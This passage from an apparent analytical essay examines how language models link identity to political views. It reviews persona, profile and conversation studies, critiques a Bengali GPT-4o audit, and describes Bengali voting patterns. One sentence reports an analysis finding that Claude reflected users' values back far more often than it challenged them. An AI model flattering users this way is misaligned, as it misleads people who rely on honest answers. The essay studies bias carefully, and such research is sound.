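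Whether a reader wrongs Denise also depends on what the reader owes her. Maitra describes Zara, who skims the news online and deletes an article because its author calls himself a "committed tea-partier", a supporter of a right-wing American movement. Zara knows little about the movement, and she trusts the author less than she should. Maitra still thinks she does him no injustice, because she never owed him a careful hearing. One could reply that Zara commits a real but trivial injustice. Maitra answers that we would still have to explain what makes some cases serious, and that Fricker does not want testimonial injustice to be too easy to commit. A juror owes a witness a fair hearing, and a representative's office arguably owes one to a constituent. A stranger who asks a chatbot how Denise probably votes is more like Zara.

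### Other descriptions of the wrong

Some complaints about political stereotypes concern an insult rather than a failed explanation or a disbelieved speaker. In 2020 Joe Biden told a radio audience that anyone who could not choose between him and Donald Trump "ain't Black", and later said he should not have been so cavalier. A Black conservative who was listening had not been trying to tell Biden anything, but the remark was still insulting because it made belonging to a group conditional on voting a certain way.

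Political philosophers would call this misrecognition. Charles Taylor, who did much to establish the idea, argued that people suffer real damage when their society shows them a demeaning or distorted picture of themselves. The idea describes the injury to Denise's standing as a Black woman, which she might feel even if the office corrected its summary at once. But it is less useful for finding out how the summary went wrong. Fricker's account helps more with that because it distinguishes between a reader lacking a concept, misapplying one and doubting Denise's word, and each of these needs a different correction.

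Computer scientists more often speak of representational harm, in which a system damages a group's standing by how it depicts the group. They contrast it with allocative harm, in which a system distributes things such as loans or jobs unfairly. The concept of representational harm suits language models because it requires neither a bad motive nor a particular speaker. Researchers can also look for this harm directly in a model's output, without first finding out who helped make the concepts.

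Its weakness is that researchers have often been vague about which depictions are harmful. Jeoung and colleagues note that earlier tests have been criticised for not defining a stereotype precisely. They define one as an exaggeration, so they can measure it against surveys. But by that definition an accurate statement about how Black Americans vote is not a stereotype, even if it leads the office to misread Denise. Fricker's neutral definition includes the accurate statement, and her account of credibility and understanding helps explain what goes wrong when someone relies on that statement where it doesn't apply.

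The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. On this view, a waiter who assumes from a customer's race that the customer will tip badly wrongs the customer merely by believing it. Similarly, an aide who silently assumes that Denise votes Democratic may wrong her, even if the aide reads her letter correctly and the guess is statistically likely to be right. On Fricker's account, this is not an injustice, because nobody has discounted Denise's word or failed to understand her.

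Beeghly reaches a related conclusion, that people can discriminate in thought alone. In one example, an employer silently expects a young woman to have a baby within ten years but hires her anyway. If discriminating simply means distinguishing between people by a trait, then all stereotyping is discrimination. Beeghly does not assume, however, that all discrimination is wrong.

Basu answers the objection that nobody should have to ignore good evidence by arguing that the moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence someone needs before believing something about another person. That may be reasonable advice for the aide, who could read the letter before forming an opinion. It is harder to apply to the model, because it is doubtful that a model believes anything. Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice does not require a believer, so it could still apply if no aide read the letter and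 the office's software counted Denise as a supporter of the bill.

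## What tests show about identity and political views in models

Denise's letter is fictional, but researchers have tested whether real models make the link between identity and politics that garbled it. The results depend heavily on how researchers introduce the identity. They can tell a model to answer as a member of a group, ask it to invent a member, or let it infer the identity from clues in a conversation. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and have since been superseded, so the numbers don't describe current models.

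### Answering a questionnaire in character

Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *The Hidden Bias*, gave eight models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The quiz's scoring is secret, so students and models judged which way each statement points. The models under test could only agree or disagree. For each direction, the researchers took the share of statements a model accepted and subtracted the share it rejected. The economic score is then:

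(result for right-wing statements − result for left-wing statements) / 2

The overall score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that accepts nine in ten left-wing statements and one in ten right-wing ones gets 0.8 for the left and −0.8 for the right, so its overall score is −0.8.

Löhr and colleagues found that all eight models they tested scored as left-wing and libertarian when given no persona. They then told each model to suppose it was, for example, a woman or a Latino person, and measured how far its scores moved. With a non-binary persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the economic axis moved 0.38 to the left, while Llama 3.3's moved only 0.08. They conclude that Gemini has learned a strong stereotype of non-binary people and that the Llama models are largely resistant to such stereotypes.

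The scores also support a less dramatic interpretation. The table shows each persona's final economic position in six of the models, calculated by adding the persona's shift to the model's starting score.

| Model | No persona | Man | Woman | Non-binary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.62 | −0.92 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.83 | −0.75 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
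| Llama 4 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.81 | −0.82 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | −0.70 | −0.78 | −0.62 | −0.78 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 got the same score when playing a non-binary person, at the far left of the scale. Llama moved less because it started almost there. Gemini also moved 0.30 to the left when playing a man, so most of its shift as a non-binary person came from being given a gender at all. The spacing of the scores suggests that one changed answer moves the score by roughly 0.08 to 0.1, so Gemini's man and non-binary person may have differed on a single economic statement. A control persona, such as "a person", would have shown how much any role changes the answers.

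The result for ethnicity is harder to dismiss. Gemini 2.0 Flash moved 0.61 to the right when it played a White person, a shift equivalent to changing several answers, while its Black and Latino personas hardly moved. The White persona still scored −0.20, which is left of centre. Löhr and colleagues did not compare the personas with real people's answers, so their data cannot show whether this shift exaggerates a real difference or brings the model closer to what White respondents think.

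Changing the language of the quiz often shifted a model's scores more than changing its persona. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores barely moved when it took the quiz in English as a French speaker, but taking it in French moved them 0.24 to the right and 0.22 towards the authoritarian end. GPT-4.1 mini moved 0.26 to the right when playing a Czech speaker and 0.49 when the quiz was in Czech. Exceptions included Llama 4, which moved further when playing an Italian speaker than when taking the quiz in Italian.

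Löhr and colleagues call the effects of language "implicit stereotypes", but a model could answer differently in Czech without associating Czech speakers with any politics. The Czech training text might discuss different issues, or the model might be worse at Czech. That would make its answers more random, which would pull a left-wing score towards the middle and look like a move to the right. The researchers had multilingual annotators check some of the translations, which makes mistranslation less likely but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

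### Comparing personas with real people

Researchers can test whether a model's persona resembles real people by giving the model a questionnaire that people have also answered. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) used statements from research on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6. The human answers came from a 2009 study of 2,212 volunteers, of whom 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative.

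The models answered first with no assigned identity, then as a liberal or a conservative, and finally as a liberal or conservative with other traits that the Pew Research Center had found to be common in that group. Without an identity, their answers did not lean consistently towards either group, whereas the scores on the Political Compass were all left-wing. Asking the models to answer as a liberal brought their answers closer to those of real liberals. Asking them to answer as a conservative worked less well, and those answers were close to the ones they gave without an identity.

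Adding the further traits made the personas match people less well. On authority and purity, the detailed personas differed significantly from every human group in the comparison, including both liberals and conservatives. The human data have limits too, since the 500 conservatives were volunteers who answered before 2010, and American conservatism has changed since then. *Political Bias in LLMs* nevertheless found a similar pattern in open models. It reports that answers varied a good deal when the researchers repeated the questionnaire, and that conservative personas matched real conservatives especially badly.

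### Inventing people

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a 200-word description of a person and then list the person's occupation, religion, politics and other attributes. The models had to describe the politics as liberal, neutral or conservative. Some prompts stated an identity, such as "a Hispanic man", and others gave only a name, such as Juan.

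When the prompt gave only a name, all four models described most people as liberal. GPT-4o mini described one of 500 people with men's names as conservative, and none of 500 with women's names. It therefore badly misrepresented Americans' political views but hardly distinguished men from women. Wang, Brignac and colleagues distinguish stereotype bias, a difference between how a model portrays two groups, from deviation bias, a difference between how it portrays a group and what that group is really like.

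Command R+, a model from Cohere, did distinguish between groups. The table gives the percentage of people it made conservative. The last column gives the American figures used for comparison, calculated from the study's effect sizes.

| People described | Name only | Identity stated | American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 24.6 | 70 | 28 |
| Women | 4.4 | 18 | 25 |
| White people | 14 | 60 | 33 |
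| Black people | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hispanic people | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Asian people | 12 | 2 | 12 |

When prompts used names to indicate gender, the model made nearly the right proportion of men conservative but far too few women. When prompts stated the gender, it was more accurate about women but made more than twice as many men conservative as it should have. A researcher who tried only one kind of prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which gender the model misrepresents.

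The 3 per cent figure for Black Americans looks like the share who identify as Republicans. Many more call themselves conservative, and plenty of those vote for Democrats. The researchers counted "Republican" as "conservative" when a model used the party's name, which hides this distinction. Compared with the share of Black Americans who call themselves conservative, the model's zero would be a much larger error than the table suggests. The error would matter to someone like Denise, because a reader could guess her party correctly and still get her opinions wrong.

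Age produced the starkest results. When the prompt described the person as a Baby Boomer, Llama 3.1 made all 50 people conservative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90 per cent and Command R+ 78 per cent. The study's figures for liberal and neutral Baby Boomers imply that at most about 42 per cent are conservative. GPT-4o mini erred in the other direction, making only 18 per cent conservative.

The researchers chose the most ethnically distinctive baby names in New York City. The models made 72 to 82 per cent of the people with "White" names Jewish and 40 to 50 per cent of those with "Black" names Muslim. Llama 3.1 made almost a quarter of the people with "White" names rabbis. The names probably suggested religious communities more than races, so the first column of the table may not measure the politics the model attaches to White or Black people in general.

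Filling in a profile may also encourage a model to choose unusual attributes. Given only names, GPT-4o mini described 93 per cent of the men as gay or bisexual, far above the share in any survey. The same tendency could explain some of the liberal profiles. Wang, Brignac and colleagues accept that listing the options in the prompt may have affected the choices.

### Views that do not fit the identity

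Denise told the office what she thought of the bill, and the software reported the opposite. In a similar experiment, Liu, Diab and Fried also told models a person's opinion outright (*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, 2024). Each persona combined an identity with an opinion that the identity makes more or less likely, based on Pew's surveys. One unlikely persona was a liberal who wants to increase military spending. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 2, wrote statements that each persona would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the stated opinion or its opposite, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 1,200.

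For political identities, 92.5 per cent of statements supported the opinion specified in the prompt when it fitted the identity, compared with 75.9 per cent when it did not. With no identity in the prompt, the figure was 91.6 per cent. A fitting identity therefore made almost no difference, but a clashing one lowered the figure by about 16 percentage points. Sometimes the models wrote in favour of the view typical of the group instead of the one specified.

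The gap was smaller for race, at 89.1 against 81.2 per cent, and for gender, at 82.8 against 78.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which followed its prompts most closely of the seven models, fell from 100 to 83.5 per cent on political identities but only from 99.4 to 98.1 on race. This is somewhat reassuring for cases like Denise's, where race was the clue. Political labels may be a special case because they consist partly of opinions. A prompt about a liberal who wants a bigger army therefore contains two conflicting instructions, while a prompt about a Black person's view of the minimum wage does not.

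Such combinations are common. Liu and colleagues calculated from Pew's data that 44.5 per cent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side. A model that represents only typical members well would misrepresent a large part of each group. These seven models are old, however, and the newer ones Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested did no worse than usual on Republican atheists after a correction for sample size.

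### Clues from a conversation

Most people never tell a chatbot to play a role, so if it links politics to their identity, it has to infer that identity from what they write. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, using more than 34,000 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They added a question to the end of each conversation and recorded how three models answered. Some were requests for advice on salaries, benefits, health or law. Others were political, such as whether countries with single-payer healthcare have had longer waits for critical surgery than the United States.

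Many of the differences between groups were statistically significant, but they were small. Out of 50 yes-or-no questions on a subject, the models answered at most about 2.5 differently for the two groups furthest apart, and usually fewer than 1.5. The answers after two individual conversations could differ on as many as 25, so most of that variation came from something in the conversations other than the user's identity.

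The models also seemed poor at identifying users' characteristics. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model from 2026, to guess them, only its guesses about gender and English proficiency were better than always choosing the most common answer. It tended to guess that users were male, young and native English speakers.

The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than the user's group did. Discussing racism, LGBTQ+ people or the plot of *The Handmaid's Tale* led to more liberal answers to later political questions, and discussing immigration policy or pets led to more conservative ones. Salary advice from Gemma, a small Google model, also varied more with topic than with group. When two users had discussed the same topic, its recommendations differed by an average of $1,494 if they belonged to the same group and $1,508 if they did not. When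 the topics differed, the averages were $1,678 and $1,681.

Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and they received slightly more liberal answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore describe topic as a proxy for identity. It appears to be only a partial proxy, since including topic in their analysis reduced the influence of identity by about 14 per cent.

This mechanism differs from the one in Denise's case. A model that gives a more liberal answer after a discussion of *The Handmaid's Tale* has not assumed anything about women, and a man who discussed the novel would get much the same answer. Women as a group may still receive different information than men do, and no single user could tell. The experiment has limits because the participants were paid to chat in English and did not ask the added questions themselves. Each test also used a single conversation,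 while a chatbot that remembers months of conversations would have many more clues.

### What a model encodes and what it uses

A model can hold information about groups that its answers do not reveal. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, looked for such information inside Mistral-7B, a small open model. Robbani used Pew surveys to calculate how far apart 169 groups, such as young Democrats and Asian Hindus, were in their opinions. He then gave the model prompts naming each group and measured how far apart the resulting patterns of internal activity were. If the model represents groups according to their opinions, groups with similar views should produce similar patterns.

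The two sets of distances matched to some extent. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the pairs of groups in exactly the same order. In the parts of the network with the best match, the correlation reached about 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion. A second family of models gave similar results.

This arrangement had little effect on the model's answers. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted opinions by less than 2 per cent of their average error. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 differed from those aged 50 to 64 by 11 percentage points, but the model's answer changed by only 1.7 points when Robbani swapped the two age groups in the prompt.

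Robbani also copied internal activity from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another to see whether the model's answer would change accordingly. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and political ideology, although the model's internal arrangement of those groups was among the least accurate. The accuracy of an arrangement therefore did not predict whether the model would use it. Robbani ran these experiments only on Mistral-7B, and much larger models may behave differently.

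Neither kind of test for stereotypes can therefore replace the other. A model whose answers hardly change with identity may still encode political associations that a different prompt would bring out. But finding an association inside the network does not show that it affects anyone, because users see only the output.

### Votes from demographic profiles

Some associations in models track how people vote. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from the profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. Each prompt, written in Czech, described a respondent's gender, age, education, region, work, income and a few other details. One respondent was a 43-year-old man without a school-leaving certificate who lived in a small village and had little interest in politics. Four OpenAI models, from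 GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, estimated the chance that each person had voted and, if they had, the chance that they voted for each party.

The researchers then multiplied the two estimates:

weight for a party = chance of voting × chance of choosing that party

A respondent with an 80 per cent chance of voting and a 50 per cent chance of choosing the populist party ANO would add 0.4 of a vote to ANO's total. Adding up these fractions gives each party's share. The best models' shares differed from the official results by about 2.5 percentage points on average, an error comparable to that of late opinion polls.

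All four models had learned from text written after the election, which makes this less impressive. GPT-4.1 came within 0.5 points on average when the researchers simply asked it for the outcome. Neruda and colleagues therefore put more weight on the pattern of support than on the totals. In GPT-4o's answers, people likely to support the centre-right coalition SPOLU were also likely to support the alliance of the Pirates and STAN, and unlikely to support ANO. Real voters behaved similarly. About 370,000 moved from the Pirate alliance to SPOLU late in the campaign, and hardly any moved between the alliance and ANO.

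Recall could also explain part of this pattern. A model trained on text about Czech politics would have learned which parties were allies, and could raise or lower its estimates for those parties together without having learned much about their voters. The better evidence that the models used the profiles is that their estimates changed with the profile details, above all education and age, which are also important in research on real elections.

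These links may be largely accurate stereotypes in Fricker's neutral sense, but they are unreliable for individuals. Neruda and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models got only 30 to 40 per cent of individual answers right in simulated social surveys, and the method works only to the extent that individual errors cancel out. That can happen in an election forecast covering thousands of people, but when an office uses the same estimate to decide what one constituent thinks, any error falls entirely on that person.

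### How the test shapes the answer

Several of these results depend on a forced choice. The Political Compass prompt did not allow undecided answers or explanations, and Löhr and colleagues acknowledge criticism that such tests give unstable results and may not reflect how models behave in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues checked whether models' multiple-choice answers predicted their writing by comparing the side each model chose in a survey question with the side it argued more reliably when prompted to. The two matched 51.5 per cent of the time, little better than chance. A questionnaire can therefore measure something real about a model and still poorly predict what it will write in a letter or a summary.

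The wording of a persona also matters. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much small open models changed their answers when one of 57 persona attributes, such as gender or risk tolerance, changed. In all six models they tested with new wording, the pattern measured with the old wording predicted the answers less well than a fresh measurement did. Changing only the examples in the prompt or the persona's country often weakened the predictions less. A finding about "a non-binary person taking part in a test" may therefore not hold when a prompt introduces the same person differently.

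Zhou and colleagues also found that developers' later training usually made models more responsive to personas, but the more responsive versions could match human survey answers less well. Most of this disadvantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted the models' confidence, although the models still put groups in the wrong order.

Different clues to the same identity can lead a model to give different answers, as the men and women in Command R+'s descriptions show. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which stating a user's group changed the answers differently than a conversation written by a member of that group did. A stated identity, a name and a conversation are therefore not interchangeable in a test. Tests of how a chatbot treats its users are most informative when they use real conversations, while tests of simulated survey respondents need to use the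 persona prompts that survey firms use.

A model may also adapt its answers to what the questioner seems to want. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe Anthropic's analysis of more than 700,000 conversations with its model Claude, in which Claude reflected users' values back to them far more often than it challenged them. A persona prompt invites similar adaptation. If a prompt says only that a person is non-binary, the obvious inference is that the questioner wants the answers to reflect it, and a human actor given the same one-line brief would probably exaggerate too. The model might not adapt its answers in this way for a non-binary user who asked for help with a tax form.

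Researchers could estimate this effect by adding a trait with no known politics, such as being left-handed. If left-handed personas also shifted politically left, the shift in non-binary personas would be weak evidence of what the model associates with non-binary people. Researchers could also list the identity among other details, as Neruda and colleagues did with gender and nine other facts about each respondent, so that the prompt no longer singles it out.

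## The Bengali study that applied Fricker's account

Das, Ahmed and Guha (2025) are among the few researchers who use Fricker to interpret tests of language models for political stereotypes. In *Auditing Political Bias in Text Generation by GPT-4*, they found that OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted towards the left when it wrote as a Bengali Muslim but not when it wrote as a Bengali Hindu. They suggested that the model stereotypes Muslims and may be failing to represent other Bengalis.

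Bengali has more than 284 million speakers, most of them in Bangladesh and the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal. About 71 per cent of Bengalis are Muslim and 28 per cent Hindu, and 59 per cent are Bangladeshi and 38 per cent Indian. Stereotypes of Muslims in Europe or America, where they are a minority, may therefore apply poorly to Bengali Muslims.

### How the test worked

The test used 2,235 political posts from a collection that Das, Ahmed and Guha described in *BTPD* (2025). The posts came from Reddit, the Bengali version of the question-and-answer site Quora, and the similar site Politics Stack Exchange, where most of the discussion is in English. The Reddit posts included 910 from two Bangladeshi forums and 255 from two West Bengal ones. To choose search terms for Quora, the researchers asked people which political topics mattered and received 74 responses through their own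 networks and student groups at two North American universities. The posts are real political discussion, unlike the statements in the Political Compass Test, but they come from people who argue about politics on these sites.

In March 2025, GPT-4o replied to the posts as each of seven personas, in 200 to 300 words of Bengali. The baseline persona's only description was "You are a Bengali." Two other personas also had left-wing or right-wing views. The two religious personas had political perspectives "deeply shaped by" Muslim or Hindu identity and Islamic or Hindu beliefs, and the two national personas had perspectives deeply shaped by Bangladeshi or Indian identity. Every prompt included an instruction to clearly reflect the persona's viewpoint.

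To compare more than 15,000 replies, Das and colleagues used a program that converts a text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with 512 dimensions, where texts with similar meanings should be close together. The comparison then had four steps:

1. For each post, they located the baseline reply (A), the left-wing reply (B), the right-wing reply (C) and one of the identity replies (D), such as the Muslim one.
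2. They subtracted A from each of the other points. B − A is the shift from the baseline to the left-wing reply, C − A is the shift to the right-wing reply, and D − A is the shift to the identity reply.
3. They measured how closely D − A pointed in the same direction as each political shift, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for shifts in the same direction, 0 for shifts at right angles and −1 for opposite shifts.
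4. They tested whether the cosine with the left-wing shift differed from the cosine with the right-wing shift across all the posts.

The baseline replies were closer to the left-wing replies than to the right-wing ones, and the difference was highly significant. Das and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o leans left by default in Bengali. That may be so, but the distances also depend on how the model role-plays each side. If it caricatures the right more crudely than the left, a centrist baseline would also be closer to the left-wing replies.

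The subject of a post made almost no difference, explaining less than 0.4 per cent of the variation in whether the baseline reply was closer to the left or the right. Das and colleagues report that posts about Indigenous peoples in Bangladesh were an exception and tended to get left-leaning replies, but the p-value was 0.03 and they had set their threshold for significance at 0.01. Not all of the ten topics their software found are real topics. The leading words of one are "assist", "sorry" and "request", which look like GPT-4 declining to translate a post. Such refusals would not have affected the replies, because the model answered the posts in their original language.

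The table gives the main results. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference.

| Persona | p-value for left-wing against right-wing shift |
|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.0072 |
| Hindu | 0.7321 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.7703 |
| Indian | 0.8704 |

Only the Muslim result passed the threshold. A one-sided test for a shift towards the left then gave a p-value of 0.0036, half the two-sided value of 0.0072, as expected from the same data. This second test shows the direction of the difference but adds no new evidence that there is one.

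### How strong the evidence is

Running four tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a significant result by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. The Muslim result misses the corrected threshold of 0.0025 at the 0.01 level that Das and colleagues chose, but meets the corrected threshold of 0.0125 at the more common 0.05 level. If no persona leaned either way, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 3 per cent of the time. The result is therefore probably not a fluke, though it would be unwise to rely on it heavily until someone repeats the experiment.

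Das and colleagues give p-values but not the size of the differences, and in a large sample even a tiny difference can be significant. The size can be roughly estimated from the p-value and the number of posts. With 2,235 posts, a p-value of 0.0072 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the Muslim persona's shift was closer to the left-wing shift than to the right-wing shift on about 52 posts in every 100. The same calculation for the baseline, whose p-value was far smaller, gives about 54 in 100. Someone who read a handful of the replies would be unlikely to notice either tendency.

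However, the embeddings may have hidden a larger difference. They came from *distiluse-base-multilingual-cased*, a program in the open-source library Sentence Transformers. The program's page gives a limit of 128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the software drops everything beyond the limit, according to the library's guide *Computing Embeddings*. Das and colleagues do not mention changing this setting. If they left it alone, each embedding covered at most the first 128 words of a 200- to 300-word reply, and probably far fewer, because such programs tend to break Bengali words into several pieces. The languages listed for this family of programs in the library's *Pretrained Models* include Hindi and Urdu but not Bengali. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a multilingual program may lose some of the nuance of Bengali.

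An embedding also reflects word choice. As Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) explain in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language*, Bengali Hindus tend to prefer words from Sanskrit, while many Bengali Muslims use words from Persian and Arabic. A shift in the Muslim replies could therefore be partly a change of vocabulary. It is not obvious why such a change would bring them closer to the left-wing replies, but cosine scores cannot distinguish it from a change of opinion.

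The table also does not establish that GPT-4o treats Muslims and Hindus differently, because Das and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of the two personas. Assuming the two results were independent and equally precise, the difference between them would have a p-value of about 0.10 if the Hindu replies leaned slightly left, or 0.03 if they leaned slightly right. Both exceed the 0.01 threshold. A direct comparison would probably be more sensitive than this estimate, because both personas answered the same posts.

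### The baseline in every comparison

Point A is part of all three shifts, so anything odd about the baseline reply affects them all. GPT-4o chooses its words partly at random, and a second baseline reply to the same post would have landed somewhere else. An invented example with four dimensions instead of 512 shows what this does to the cosines. Suppose the four replies belong at these points:

- A, the baseline: (0, 0, 0, 0)
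- B, the left-wing reply: (3, 0, 0, 0)
- C, the right-wing reply: (0, 4, 0, 0)
- D, the identity reply: (0, 0, 3, 0)

Each persona differs from the baseline in its own way, so D − A is at right angles to both political shifts and both cosines are 0. The identity has nothing to do with left or right. Now suppose the baseline reply happens to be at (0, 0, 0, 2).

| | A at (0, 0, 0, 0) | A at (0, 0, 0, 2) |
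|---|---|---|
| B − A | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, −2) |
| C − A | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, −2) |
| D − A | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3, −2) |
| Cosine of D − A with B − A | 0 | 4 / (√13 × √13) = 0.31 |
| Cosine of D − A with C − A | 0 | 4 / (√13 × √20) = 0.25 |

The same −2 now appears in every shift and makes them all look alike. It makes up more of B − A than of C − A, because B is closer to the baseline, so the identity reply seems to lean left. In the real data the left-wing replies were also closer to the baseline, so this error favours the result that Das and colleagues found. The cause need not be chance. The baseline prompt is the only one that does not mention politics, and anything the other six personas share as a result would pull their shifts together in the same way.

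The error cannot fully explain why the Muslim replies leaned left, because the Hindu, Bangladeshi and Indian replies shared the same baselines and did not. Since the error distorts short shifts most, it could produce a lean in the Muslim replies alone only if they were closer to the baseline than the others were. That would itself be a real difference between the personas. The error may also have pushed all four personas to the left, with the other three appearing neutral only because their replies really leaned slightly right. In that case the Muslim persona may have been to the left of the others without being left-wing.

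Das and colleagues could remove the random part of the error by generating two baseline replies to each post and measuring the political shifts from one and the identity shift from the other. A chance peculiarity in one baseline would then no longer affect both measurements.

### The reading through Fricker

Das and colleagues use Fricker's account to conclude that GPT-4o "stereotypically associates Muslim identity with certain political views" and may fail to "adequately recognize or represent the hermeneutical standpoint" of the other groups they tested.

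The prompts weaken the first conclusion. They described the person's politics as deeply shaped by being Muslim and instructed GPT-4o to make this clear, so the experiment cannot show that the model would connect religion with politics unprompted. They also excluded the many Bengali Muslims who keep their faith and their politics apart. However, the prompts did not specify a political leaning. A Bengali whose politics come from Islamic belief might just as easily support an Islamist party, so a lean to the left still needs explaining.

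Das and colleagues offer two explanations for the overlap. GPT-4o may have carried over an assumption from Western countries, where the left often defends Muslims as a religious minority. They connect this with what other scholars call a "colonial impulse" in computing. Alternatively, the overlap may be real, because scholars from formerly colonised Muslim countries have written a good deal of postcolonial theory, much of it left-wing. If the first explanation is right, the Muslim persona should often write as a member of a vulnerable minority, and if the second is right, it should write about empire and partition. A Bengali speaker could check a few hundred of the replies for this.

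A third possible explanation is that GPT-4o usually wrote the right-wing replies as a Hindu nationalist. The prompt did not mention a country. In Kolkata, India, a right-wing Bengali is likely to support the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu-nationalist party that governs the country. In Dhaka, Bangladesh, a right-wing Bengali may support Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party. If the right-wing replies were mostly Hindu nationalist, the Muslim replies would look left-wing simply because they disagreed with Hindu nationalism. The Hindu replies should then have leaned right, but they did not. This counts against the explanation unless the error in the baseline cancelled the lean.

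The second conclusion, about the other groups' standpoints, does not follow from the results. A high p-value means that the test failed to detect a lean, and even proof that there was no lean would not show that a standpoint was missing. If half of a group votes left and half votes right, an accurate model would show no lean overall. Detecting a lean also does not show that a standpoint is present. The Muslim persona is the only one to which GPT-4o seems to have given a political direction, so on this evidence it is more likely than the others to have been stereotyped.

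Testing whether a standpoint is missing would require asking about its content. In 1965, during a war with India, the government of Pakistan began taking over land whose owners it classed as enemies, most of them Hindus in what is now Bangladesh. Bangladesh continued the practice after independence under the name "vested property". A researcher could describe a Hindu family's loss of its land to a model without using that name, and check whether the model's answer identifies the practice or suggests an ordinary boundary dispute. GPT-4o could pass or fail this test regardless of its left-right political position.

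Elsewhere in the paper, Das and colleagues interpret the same result differently. They suggest that the default left-wing tendency persists for Muslim personas but not for Hindu ones, so the model favours the Bengali majority and marginalises the minority. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4o mistakes Bengali Muslims for a minority. The measure also can't support it, because a cosine gives the direction in which the Muslim replies moved from the baseline, but not how far. To show that GPT-4o assumes by default that a Bengali is Muslim, the researchers would need to find that the Muslim replies were closer to the baseline than the Hindu ones were.

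### How Bengali Muslims and Hindus vote

Das and colleagues did not compare the replies with the opinions of real Bengalis, so their experiment cannot show whether the link between Muslims and the left is false. Surveys and elections partly answer that question, but the answer depends on the country.

In a policy brief based on a telephone survey of Bangladeshi adults, Ahmed, Islam and Satter (2026) placed people on an economic axis and a social one. The average respondent was left of centre on economics, at −2.33, and mildly conservative on social questions, at 1.04. Of those surveyed, 78.4 per cent were both economically left-wing and socially conservative, while 1.3 per cent were the reverse. About nine in ten Bangladeshis are Muslim, so these figures mostly describe Muslims. An accurate Bangladeshi Muslim persona would favour a strong state role in the economy and a public role for religion,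 a combination that a single left-right axis represents poorly. Das and colleagues list the single axis among their study's limitations. If the Muslim persona's replies leaned left because they discussed prices and wages, the Bangladeshi persona's replies should have leaned left too, since the two personas describe largely the same people.

Hindus in Bangladesh have traditionally supported the Awami League, the more left-wing of the main parties. They saw its leader, Sheikh Hasina, as a defender of the secular state, according to the Asia Society's *A Landslide Victory for Bangladesh's National Party*. An uprising removed Hasina in 2024, and the League was absent from the February 2026 election. Wary of Jamaat, Hindus turned to the centre-right Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which won easily. Before the vote, the analyst Altaf Parvez told DW that the country had swung from the centre-left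 to the centre-right or beyond. GPT-4o was trained mostly on text written before the uprising, so even an association that was accurate during training could have been out of date by the time of the experiment.

The pattern in West Bengal is nearly the opposite. In *Religious Polarisation, Economic Vulnerability, and Electoral Realignment*, Dey, Natarajan and Sahoo (2026) studied six elections in the state between 2011 and 2024. Until 2016, the share of Muslims in a constituency was only weakly related to how it voted. From 2019, constituencies with more Muslims gave many more votes to the Trinamool Congress, a regional party known for its welfare schemes, and fewer to the BJP. Among mainly Hindu areas, those with more casual farm labourers were more likely to stay with Trinamool, while those with more regular farm labourers moved to the BJP. These figures are for constituencies, so they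 cannot show how any individual voted.

These votes may have little to do with left-wing belief. Dey and colleagues cite studies of the 2024 election that describe Muslim support for Trinamool as a "politics of survival" in the face of Hindu nationalism. That support can also shift. Sen (2026) reports in *West Bengal Assembly Election* that Trinamool won all 32 of West Bengal's Muslim-majority seats in 2021 but only 23 in 2026. Some of its Muslim voters seem to have moved to the Communists, and others to the Congress party or to parties that represent Muslim interests. The BJP took power with 207 of the 294 seats, helped by what Sen calls unprecedented Hindu consolidation.

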